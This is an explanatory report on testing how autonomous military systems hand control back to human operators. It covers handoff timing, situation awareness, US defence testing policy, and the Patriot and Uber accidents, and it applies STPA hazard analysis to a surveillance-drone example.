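# Testing how autonomous military systems hand control back to human operators when conditions go wrong

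## What a handoff is and how it unfolds

A handoff is the return of a task or control from an autonomous system to a person. An uncrewed aircraft may fly itself for hours and then signal its operator to take over steering. A robotic truck may stop at an obstacle and wait for a remote driver. The person on the receiving end may have been watching the machine, supervising several others, or doing something unrelated. The outcome depends on how quickly that person can understand the situation and act, and on how much time is available. Military evaluators test handoffs to measure both times before a system enters service. Much of the military data is not public, so much of the available knowledge comes from civil aviation, process plants and road vehicles.

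### Autonomy and the operator's role

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve goals independently of external control. Artificial intelligence is one way to achieve this, but machine learning is not required, so a vehicle that runs on elaborate hand-written rules can also be autonomous. A single machine can be more autonomous in some tasks than in others.

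Every autonomous system has an operating envelope, the set of conditions in which its designers expect it to perform as specified. Off-nominal conditions or behaviour are those the system was not designed or approved for, whether the cause is a fault, the environment or an enemy. DoD gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that relies on the Global Positioning System (GPS). The aircraft was built for a low-intensity conflict, but commanders later need it in a war where the enemy denies GPS. A broken sensor can also make a system off-nominal, even on a clear day in familiar terrain.

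Testers commonly distinguish three roles for the operator. An operator *in the loop* takes part in each decision, for instance by approving or rejecting the system's recommendations. An operator *on the loop* supervises a system that acts on its own, and can intervene. When the operator is *out of the loop*, the system runs without human oversight. One system can move among all three during a mission, and DoD wants testers to cover those transitions, as well as cases where an expected human intervention doesn't happen.

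Those definitions describe a design. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) applies the same terms to the person's state. Drivers are in the loop when they physically control the vehicle and monitor the situation, on the loop when they monitor without physical control, and out of the loop when they have stopped monitoring. The difference matters to a tester because an operator who is on the loop according to the design documents may have stopped monitoring an hour into a quiet flight.

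### Who starts a handoff, and what comes back

Sometimes the system initiates the handoff. DoD describes a ground vehicle that detects a construction crew ahead, pulls over, stops and signals a control room. A remote operator drives it through the single open lane, and the vehicle then resumes driving itself. Stopping is this vehicle's fallback, which is what a system does by itself if nobody takes over. An aircraft might loiter or return to base.

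Sometimes the operator sees a problem and intervenes without being asked. Testers then have no request to time the response from, so they need another starting point, such as when the fault first appeared on the display.

Runtime assurance can also force the change: a separate monitor watches the autonomy and switches to a safe controller when the system is about to break a limit. If the operator then has to take over, the aircraft may have just made an abrupt manoeuvre for reasons that are not obvious from the ground.

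Handoffs also differ in what control the person gets back. In a model from driving research, Merat and colleagues describe three nested control loops. The innermost loop is moment-to-moment control of speed and direction, over milliseconds to seconds. The middle loop covers manoeuvres such as changing lanes, over seconds to minutes, and the outermost is navigation, over minutes to hours. A handoff that returns steering therefore makes very different demands from one that returns a navigation choice, such as whether to continue or divert. But the loops depend on one another, so an operator who only has to choose a new route still needs to know where the aircraft is and how it is flying.

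An engagement decision, whether to fire on a target, fits this scheme less well. The operator may have seconds or an hour to make it, and needs knowledge of the target and the people near it that steering does not require.

### One handoff, from fault to recovery

In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed aircraft that navigates by satellite is flying towards airspace it must not enter, while one operator supervises it from the ground.

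The fault begins (T0) when an enemy transmitter starts to interfere with the satellite signal. If the transmitter jams the signal, the receiver loses its fix and the aircraft can detect the problem (T1) almost at once. If it sends counterfeit signals instead, the receiver keeps reporting a position, but the wrong one. The aircraft can then find the error only by checking against another source, such as inertial sensors that estimate movement from acceleration and rotation. Until it does, the display shows the aircraft on course while the autopilot steers it off course. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) warned that automatic control can similarly hide a failure by correcting for its effects, until the trend is beyond control.

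After detecting the fault, the aircraft sends a request, which reaches the operator's station (T2) after whatever delay the data link adds. The operator notices it (T3), perhaps late if dealing with other alerts, then works out where the aircraft really is, how long its position has been wrong, and which way it is drifting (T4). The operator decides what to do (T5), for example to turn away on a compass heading, and takes the first effective action (T6). The aircraft is stable again (T7) once it holds a safe course using a position source the operator can trust.

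| Interval | What takes up the time | Part of takeover time? | Effect on the time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 to T1 | The aircraft detects the fault | No | Shortens it in advance |
| T1 to T2 | The request travels to the operator | No | Shortens it in advance |
| T2 to T3 | The operator notices | Yes | Uses it up |
| T3 to T4 | The operator rebuilds the picture | Yes | Uses it up |
| T4 to T5 | The operator decides | Yes | Uses it up |
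| T5 to T6 | The operator acts | Yes | Uses it up |
| T6 to T7 | The aircraft recovers | No | A slower recovery brings its end forward |

Takeover time runs from T2 to T6. The time budget also starts at T2, but it ends at the last moment when an operator's action can still prevent the loss, which here is the last moment when a turn would keep the aircraft out of the forbidden airspace. The operator is in time only if the takeover time fits inside the budget. Detection delay is not part of either quantity, but it can shorten the budget. If the boundary is a fixed distance ahead, an aircraft that takes ten seconds longer to detect the interference leaves its operator ten seconds less to act. A tester who timed only the operator might blame the operator for a delay in detection.

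An action is effective only if it helps the aircraft, so silencing the alarm or turning the wrong way does not stop the clock. The stages between the request and the effective action overlap more than the table suggests, since people often start to act before they have finished working out what is happening. Data logs can record when the request arrived and when the operator sent a command, but they do not directly show when the operator understood the situation.

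### The picture the operator has to rebuild

That understanding is called situation awareness. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) sets out the standard account, which has three levels: perceiving the system and its surroundings, understanding them, and predicting what they will do.

At level 1, perception, the operator sees the alert and the aircraft's heading, altitude and position on the map. At level 2, comprehension, the operator understands that the position on the map is false and that the aircraft has been drifting east. At level 3, projection, the operator can foresee that the aircraft will cross the boundary in about two minutes on its present heading. An operator who has reached only level 1 can read every number on the screen correctly and still steer by the false position.

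Endsley named attention and working memory, the small amount a person can hold in mind at once, as critical limits on forming this awareness. A handoff strains both because the operator has to take in many facts quickly while the aircraft keeps moving. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act at once has to rely on minimal information.

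### Why automation makes the handoff harder

Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of other tasks, including handling abnormal conditions that nobody could specify in advance. When one of those conditions arises, something is probably already wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

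Automation tends to weaken operators' manual skills, which decay without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to correct and when. Bainbridge noted that a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may perform like a novice, overcorrecting and making the process swing around its target. The operator then has trouble telling whether the swings come from the fault or from the corrections. Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people retrieve best what they use often, and classroom teaching without practice does little to replace it. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

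Monitoring does not fill the gap. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The final irony she drew from this is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

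The paper argues from other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. The half-hour figure describes people watching for rare events, so it does not by itself set a shift length for a drone crew with other work to do. Experiments do support the central claim. Merat and colleagues cite work by Wickens and Kessel from 1979 and 1981, in which pilots outside the control loop were slower to detect changes in how the controlled system responded, and recovered less well, than pilots who had stayed in manual control. Merat and colleagues were more guarded about cars. They wrote that more automation is commonly suggested to compromise drivers' ability to intervene, but that there was still no concrete evidence for this in 2018.

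Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process at all. For slower failures, responses that operators had practised until they were second nature could give them time to think. A handoff test therefore examines a design choice as well as an operator, because it may show that the task should never have gone back to a person.

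### Why separate tests miss the handoff

Suppose engineers find that the aircraft detects interference and sends its request in 95 of 100 trials. Trainers test operators who know that the satellite signal has gone, and 95 of 100 fly the aircraft safely away. Multiplying the two rates gives a success rate of about 90 per cent, but the calculation wrongly assumes that operators in service will be in the same state as those tested, who were alert, had one aircraft to look after and knew what was wrong. An operator in service has to notice the request, interpret it and recover from whatever the automation did in the minutes before.

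The two halves can also fail together. Jamming that blocks the satellite signal may also degrade the data link, so that the request arrives late and the display freezes when the operator needs it. The jamming then shortens the time budget and lengthens the takeover time, and testing each half separately would miss that combination. Even in a joint test, reaction time alone would not reveal the whole problem, because an operator can misunderstand the situation and still respond quickly. DoD cautions that traditional measures such as reaction time or accuracy may not capture human performance in a complex, changing environment.

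An AI system's results can change greatly when its setting changes. National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, because of factors its developers discovered only in the field. The system was a poor fit for the workplace, but the case involved no handoff, so it is only indirect evidence about handoffs. The book also reports finding little research or guidance on evaluating people and AI together at the limits of the AI's abilities, which is where handoffs occur. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that studies defence, adds that technical measures of a module or system may not reflect operational performance.

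### Developmental and operational testing

Evaluators test the aircraft and its operator together in two settings. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, so that they can find and fix faults. In operational testing, typical users operate the system in realistic conditions, and the results inform the decision on whether to field it. In its manual on operational testing of autonomous systems, DoD (2024) requires evaluators to determine effectiveness, suitability, survivability and, where it applies, lethality. The manual also calls for evaluating the AI together with the human-machine team and the whole system. For operational tests of cybersecurity, DoD (2023) requires representative users and an operationally representative environment, which may include training, support documents and the help desk.

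For the lost satellite signal, a developmental test team might replay the same interference dozens of times, change the wording of the alert and compare how soon people notice it. Engineers or test pilots who know what is coming can take part in these tests, but their reaction times are poor evidence of how long an ordinary operator would take in the middle of a shift. The operational test has to measure that. In live trials of either kind, a trained safety operator may stand by to disconnect the autonomy, and evaluators must distinguish that person's interventions from those of the operator under test.

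The two kinds of testing have traditionally been done in separate stages, one after the other. DoD now favours a continuum in which they overlap. It also wants testers involved while a programme is still writing its requirements, because engineers have to build the means of testing an autonomous system into its design. For handoffs, this includes logging when the aircraft detected the fault and when its request reached the operator. Without these times, evaluators will struggle to tell whether a delay came from the detector, the link or the operator.

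## What defence policy asks testers to show

American evaluators planning a handoff test must follow two Department of Defense (DoD) documents. Manual 5000.101 (2024), on operational testing, lists what test agencies must evaluate in AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs weapons that choose or engage targets with some degree of autonomy. DoD also offers advice in its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, which it states is not a directive.

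The two binding documents cover different machines. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the surveillance aircraft that loses its satellite signal, but the manual does. If the programme later armed the aircraft, the directive would also cover the aircraft's autonomous functions.

| Document | Force | Systems covered | What bears most on handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
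| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Binding | AI-enabled and autonomous systems that DoD acquires, armed or not, with some kinds of AI excluded | Whether users can predict the system and react when it misbehaves |
| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | Binding | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems | Interfaces, deactivation, and ending an engagement or asking the operator |
| DoD guidebook | Advice | Military autonomous systems that act physically | Methods for testing people and autonomy together |

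### Predicting the system and reacting to it

The manual requires any judgement of whether a system is effective and suitable to take human-machine integration into account. Two of the requirements for this integration come close to describing a handoff. Evaluators must assess how well the user can predict and interpret the system's actions across the operating envelope, "including when the system exits the expected performance envelope". They must also assess how well the user can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to prevent unintended performance and mission outcomes.

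These duties lead to different trials for the surveillance aircraft. When jamming removes the satellite fix, the operator should be able to predict whether the aircraft will hold its heading, loiter or turn for home. An operator who expects it to loiter may misread a turn for home as a second fault. When the enemy sends counterfeit signals, the aircraft may make no request, and the operator has to notice, for instance, that the camera view no longer matches the map. An operator who learned every fallback in training could predict the aircraft's behaviour well and still fail to notice that it has drifted off course.

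A trial that never leaves the specified conditions cannot satisfy the duty on prediction. The duty on reaction implies a deadline, because even a correct response is too late once the aircraft has crossed the boundary. The manual gives no figure for that deadline.

The manual also lists "response time", defined as how quickly the system responds to the user or other inputs, and "workload", defined as how much work the system can handle. Both measure the system, though a reader could easily mistake them for measures of the operator. An evaluator could report both without measuring takeover time.

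Test planners have other duties. A programme's overall test strategy must include a plan for evaluating the human-machine team and provide for simulating infrequent and dangerous conditions. Test plans must account for features of the environment that could push the system outside its expected parameters. DoD also calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. Once the system is in service, test organisations must support ways of monitoring and governing it, such as automatic alerts, disengagement, and a return to safer modes.

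Under these rules, a test agency can fulfil its duty even if operators fail. If half the operators in a trial missed the drift, the agency would have to measure and report it, and other officials would decide what to do about the aircraft. Test agencies must also define what makes a test adequate. The manual's examples concern datasets, such as how far the test data differ from the training data, and none concerns the number of operators or handoffs.

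### The kinds of AI the manual excludes

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or plans. DoD plans to extend the manual to cover them when test procedures mature.

The exclusion matters for handoffs because these techniques can affect both how the system behaves and how the operator understands it. A flight controller that learned by trial and reward in simulation may recover from a gust in a way no pilot would choose, which makes its next move hard to predict. A language model that summarises alerts for the operator could omit that the position is false. In either case, the manual does not specifically require the programme to evaluate whether users can predict the AI or catch its errors.

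The manual's exclusions are not clear-cut, however. It names hallucinations among the hazards that test plans must account for, and defines them as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. It also leaves open how its rules apply to an aircraft that combines a supervised image recogniser with a generative planner. Weapons that use the excluded techniques must still be tested, because Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of weapons that incorporate AI and makes no exception for those techniques.

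The gap may already affect systems on their way into service. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes the Pentagon's announced plan to field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. The department's chief AI officer called the planned system a network of AI agents. If those agents run on generative models, as many commercial agents do, the manual's procedures do not apply to them.

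### Weapons that must stop or ask

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. It permits autonomous weapons, subject to testing and review, and defines them as weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

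One provision directly creates a handoff. A weapon must complete its engagement within limits on time, area and other factors that are consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain more operator input before continuing. For example, an operator might give a loitering munition, which circles while it searches for a target, twenty minutes to search a patch of ground. If it finds no target in that time, it can break off or ask for an extension, but continuing without a reply would breach the rule.

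A test of that provision needs to show that the munition detects when it has reached the limit and holds fire while it waits for a reply, and that the operator knows enough to answer. An operator who grants every extension without checking whether civilians have entered the area provides input but exercises little judgement. The directive does not state how long the weapon may wait.

The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators. The Department of Defense gives the example of an interface that clearly indicates which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. This guards against a handoff that leaves neither of them in control. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. Deactivation alone does not complete a takeover. When an autopilot switches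 off, for example, someone still has to fly the aircraft.

The directive comes closer to setting a time limit for operator-supervised weapons. It defines them as weapons designed so that operators can intervene and terminate engagements, including after a failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The programme has to work out how many seconds that gives the operator to intervene.

The directive lists faulty human-machine interaction and human error among the causes of failure, along with jamming, spoofing and degraded communications. A missed handoff can therefore be a failure of the weapon system, even if the operator made the last mistake. The department wants the weapon to meet its mission objectives while the probability and consequences of unintended engagements are reduced to acceptable levels, which need not be the lowest possible.

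Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. At the later review, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that tests or other demonstrations have shown the interfaces, training and tactics to allow appropriate human judgement. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles by engaging incoming objects in time-critical or saturation attacks. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on testing and interfaces, but they include some of those that leave an operator least time to step in. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

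After initial operational testing, the Pentagon's operational test director can require more tests of any new operating state, and changes to how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. A software update that changed when an aircraft signals its operator to take over could plausibly require such retesting.

### Advice on testing people and autonomy together

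In the guidebook, DoD admits that its models and measures for human-autonomy teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature". Nine months earlier, the manual had required evaluation of such teams, although there was no agreed way to do it. Evaluators therefore have to choose and defend their own measures, which may make results from different programmes hard to compare.

A related problem, according to the guidebook, is that requirements are often incomplete, subjective or untestable. If a contract requires only "timely" operator intervention, neither the builder nor the tester knows what would count as late. DoD also warns that autonomy moves responsibility for safety from the user towards the designer, developer and tester. A handoff returns part of that responsibility to the user, often when the user knows least about the situation.

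DoD's advice to test transitions between operator roles implies a different emphasis for each role. With an operator in the loop, a tester might mix bad recommendations with good ones and see which the operator rejects. With an operator on the loop, it is harder to test whether the operator notices a fault after a long quiet period and steps in without being asked. With the operator out of the loop, handling a fault depends mostly on the system's own fallback, and testers should also check whether anyone can regain control.

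The handoff protocol, the agreed sequence by which one side offers control and the other confirms that it has taken it, needs its own tests. If the data link loses the confirmation, the operator may start steering while the autopilot is still correcting the course. If the aircraft releases control as soon as it sends the request, without waiting for a reply, nobody may be flying it for several seconds. A tester can produce both faults by delaying or dropping individual messages.

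The guidebook includes runtime assurance and assurance cases among its methods. Assurance cases are structured arguments linking a safety claim to its evidence. The guidebook does not cover automated tasks in human-operated systems, such as an autopilot flying a crewed aircraft, even though much of the research on handoffs comes from crewed flight decks.

Directive 3000.09 also makes the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) responsible for guidance on testing AI in weapons. The CDAO's 2024 guidance on human systems integration, which means fitting a system to its users, is advisory too. It includes those users in what testers evaluate, alongside the AI model.

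### No takeover time and no pass mark

Neither binding document sets a takeover time or a pass mark for handoffs, and any set by the advisory texts would not be binding. Under the directive, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the metrics for developmental testing and the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons. The operational test director oversees standards for operational testing. Individual programmes may have numerical limits in documents that are not public.

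A robotic truck that has stopped at an obstacle can wait minutes for its remote driver, while an aircraft heading for forbidden airspace may have less than two. A time limit that suited the truck would be useless for the aircraft, which is a good reason not to set a single limit in a general rule.

Because neither the manual nor the directive sets a pass mark, a programme office can decide what counts as success after seeing the results. Suppose 18 of 20 operators turn the aircraft in time. The aircraft failed if the test plan required 19, but if the plan set no threshold, the office can present 90 per cent as a strong result. Anyone judging a test report should therefore check whether the threshold was in the plan before the trial began.

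Britain's closest counterpart is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is a directive and so is binding, like the American manual, but it covers AI across British defence, not only weapons or operational testing. It puts into practice the ministry's ethical principles for AI, which include human-centricity, responsibility and understanding, and makes senior people responsible for ensuring that their organisations follow them. It is less specific than the American manual about what to observe in a trial and puts more weight on who must answer for the system. Such a broad directive is unlikely to set a takeover time for one kind of drone, so a British programme also has to justify its own limit.

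### Who does the testing

The military services' operational test agencies plan and run operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose Pentagon office issued the manual, oversees their work. The director approves operational test plans for major programmes, evaluates whether autonomous weapons under the office's oversight have met its standards, and rules on those programmes' requests to depart from the manual.

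In May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. His memorandum cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, objected that such a small staff might not be able to oversee critical programmes adequately.

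All the duties in the manual still apply after the cut. The service agencies must evaluate whether operators can predict and react to their systems, but the central office has fewer people to question a weak plan. This is a particular concern for handoffs because there is no common pass mark, so much depends on a reviewer asking why the programme chose its threshold or why it warned its operators in advance.

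New organisations are also taking on test work. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Hegseth's memorandum of 30 September 2026 set a path towards a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The article names the bodies to watch as the Pentagon's portfolio office for unmanned systems for developmental testing, and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate committee's defence bill would give a similar command its own operational test authority, though only the Senate version included the provision. The plans were still developing in December, when Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* reported new guidance from the project's leaders.

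A task force that trains operators and deploys the systems should know what a realistic shift looks like, which could improve the trials. But it would also be under pressure to field the systems it tests. The memorandum calls for a new acquisition process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, and an obvious way to save time would be to shorten or drop slow trials with unwarned operators. This makes independent review more important, but the office that provides it has lost about half its staff.

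### Human control in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as the latest update, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the new version as pending in July. It is unclear from public reporting whether the department met the deadline, so a test planner should confirm which version is in force.

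The memorandum requires AI for national security to be controllable, among other qualities, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions. A successful handoff in abnormal conditions would be evidence of controllability, but the memorandum sets no time limit for the corrective action. It also gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Those methods could eventually include thresholds for operators, though the memorandum allows classified versions.

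Analysts disagree about how far the new directive should reach. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that people still read the definition of an autonomous weapon as if it meant the drone or munition. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike can also select and engage targets, so CSIS would include any such software in the definition. This would extend review to handoffs in which a commander takes back decisions affecting hundreds of drones at once. Just Security favours tighter definitions over an overhaul, and warns that people routinely confuse categories such as semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. The confusion matters to testers because the category determines whether an operator must select the target or only be able to stop the attack.

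According to NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, without publishing it, and the doctrine is moving towards human supervision of AI. It says that humans initiate actions in current practice, but a new chapter on the future of targeting foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

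Both accounts can be true, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter concerns the future. Directive 3000.09 has never generally required what the official assured, since it allows weapons that select and engage targets without further operator input. Evaluators should therefore determine the operator's role from the system's design and planned use. If the AI starts the action and the operator only monitors it, the trial has to test whether the operator can notice an error and stop the attack in time.

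## Finding the handoffs that need testing

A test team begins by listing the ways control can pass from the system to a person and what triggers each one, using design documents as a starting point. Suppose the surveillance aircraft has five modes: flying its mission, loitering, returning to base, recovering under runtime assurance, and following the operator's steering. Each mode could in principle lead to any of the other four, which makes 20 transitions, and four of those end with the operator in control. If any of six triggers, such as a lost satellite signal, a weak data link or another aircraft nearby, could cause each of those four, there would be 24 handoffs. The list should include transitions that the designers consider impossible, because a software fault may produce one anyway.

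Some changes of control are easy to overlook because nobody calls them handoffs. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. Runtime assurance can adjust the network's commands to prevent a collision. Separate safety trips can switch off the experimental system and restore the aircraft's ordinary handling, and a safety pilot on board can take over at any time. Taking over while runtime assurance is correcting a turn is a different task from taking over in level flight, so the two cases need separate entries in the list of handoffs to test.

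Design documents also leave out situations that their writers did not foresee. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) analysed flight tests of an autonomous system for landing helicopters. The system could land them under controlled conditions, but not in situations that nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would use judgement. Accident records can fill some of these gaps, because they contain handoffs that designers did not plan for.

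### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects by radar and can fire automatically or with its crew's approval. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

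*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) reports the findings of the inquiry into the Tornado loss. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew saw a missile symbol heading straight for them. They sent an identification signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery lacked its own data link to headquarters, which limited the crew's view of other air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

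The crew read the display correctly, but the display gave them little reason to doubt the classification. *Patriot System Performance* (US Defense Science Board, 2005) described a largely automatic operating procedure and crews trained to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, so even a rare misclassification had many chances to occur.

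A simulator trial could expose the problem by cutting the crew's link to headquarters and adding heavy friendly air traffic. One friendly aircraft would fail to answer the identification signal while flying a path that met the software's criteria for a missile. Evaluators would count how many crews held fire and note what information made them hesitate. If the trial included only real threats, crews would score well by firing quickly.

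### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. A safety operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

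| Time relative to impact | Event | Warning to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | None |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | The classification changes repeatedly, including to bicycle and unknown object | None |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software predicts a collision but holds back its response for one second | None |
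| 0.2 seconds before | The car begins to slow gently | Alarm sounds |
| 0.02 seconds before | The operator takes the steering wheel | Alarm has sounded |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes | Too late |

The operator looked up from a phone about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

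The car travelled roughly 100 metres between first detecting Herzberg and sounding the alarm, which left the operator effectively no time to respond. The operator braked 0.9 seconds after the alarm, which is a quick response, but it was too late to help.

The engineers had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. They had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier movement when predicting its path. Testers could have found the late warning on a closed track, without an operator, by pushing a dummy and a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk and measuring the time from detection to alarm. Finding out whether operators kept watching would have required a separate trial in which they drove the same quiet route for hours.

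### The four steps of STPA

Uber's software largely did what its engineers had designed it to do, so a search for broken parts would have missed much of the danger. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for finding unsafe commands and interactions as well as broken parts. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas described it in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), and DoD includes it among its methods for testing autonomous systems. It has four steps.

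1. **Define the losses and hazards.** For the surveillance aircraft, one loss is flying into forbidden airspace. A hazard is a state that could lead to that loss, such as the aircraft heading for the boundary while neither the autopilot nor the operator corrects it. The analysts then write a constraint that rules the hazard out: for example, either the autopilot or the operator must have control at every moment, and the display must show which.
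2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what gives commands, what those commands act on, and what feedback comes back. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, controllers with more authority appear above the things they control. A handoff changes who controls the aircraft's flight, so it helps to draw the structure before, during and after the change.
3. **Find the unsafe commands.** Analysts go through every command and consider when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
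4. **Explain how each unsafe command could come about.** The cause may be a failure, but it may also be missing feedback or a false belief about the state of the system.

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) illustrates the last two steps with an example based on the X-47B, an experimental US Navy drone that could land on aircraft carriers. The drone estimates the crosswind from how far it slips sideways at altitude. The estimate is too high for a landing, so the drone aborts, although it has too little fuel for another attempt. The remote operator could force the landing but expects the drone to land by itself, because a ground report describes the crosswind as acceptable and the drone does not send its own estimate. The drone gives no warning before it aborts. If the operator requests another landing, the drone will abort again.

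Every component in this example works as designed. The operator has the authority to prevent the loss but lacks the information to use it in time. A test team could recreate the case by giving the drone and the operator different wind data, then measuring how long the operator takes to force the landing.

### Working through one command

For the surveillance aircraft, the command to examine is "return control to the operator". The table lists unsafe versions of this command by type, with a trial for each type.

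| Failure type | Unsafe version | Test case | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never given | Counterfeit signals pull the aircraft off course, but it does not return control | Feed the receiver a slowly drifting false position while the camera shows the real ground below | The aircraft requests a handoff, or the operator notices the drift, in time to turn |
| Given when the operator cannot accept it | The aircraft hands over while the operator is dealing with another emergency | Start an emergency on a second aircraft, then trigger the handoff | The aircraft stays under control until the operator accepts |
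| Given too late, or before the needed data are displayed | The request arrives after the last safe turn, or the operator still sees a false position | Delay the request in some runs and the correct position data in others | The operator turns the right way before the boundary |
| Released too soon or held too long | The autopilot stops steering before the operator confirms, or continues afterwards | Delay the operator's confirmation in some runs and the autopilot's release in others | The log shows one controller at every moment |

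The command may never come because the aircraft fails to detect the counterfeit signals, or because it detects a discrepancy too small to trigger an alert. Engineers might have set the alert threshold high to avoid false alarms, much as Uber's engineers delayed braking. The test team should run both cases, because a better detector would fix only one of them. If the operator is supposed to catch the drift, the team should also do a run with the aircraft's detector disabled.

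An operator may be unable to accept control because they are overloaded, the data link is broken or they are away from the station. The table uses workload, but the team should test all three. In each run, the log needs to show whether the aircraft waited for the operator to accept control or assumed that they had.

Tests of handoff timing need numerical limits. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, turns unsafe commands into requirements with blanks for the command, the condition and the time limit. For example, an engineer might write that the aircraft shall request a handoff within five seconds of losing a reliable position. A tester can check that requirement, but the five-second limit still needs to be justified. Requesting a handoff too early can also be dangerous. If the alert appears before the display has removed the false position, an operator who reacts quickly may use that position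 to choose a heading.

The same template works for commands that last too long. One requirement might be that the autopilot must stop steering within half a second after the operator confirms, and another that it must not stop before then. If only one is tested, a fix for it could break the other.

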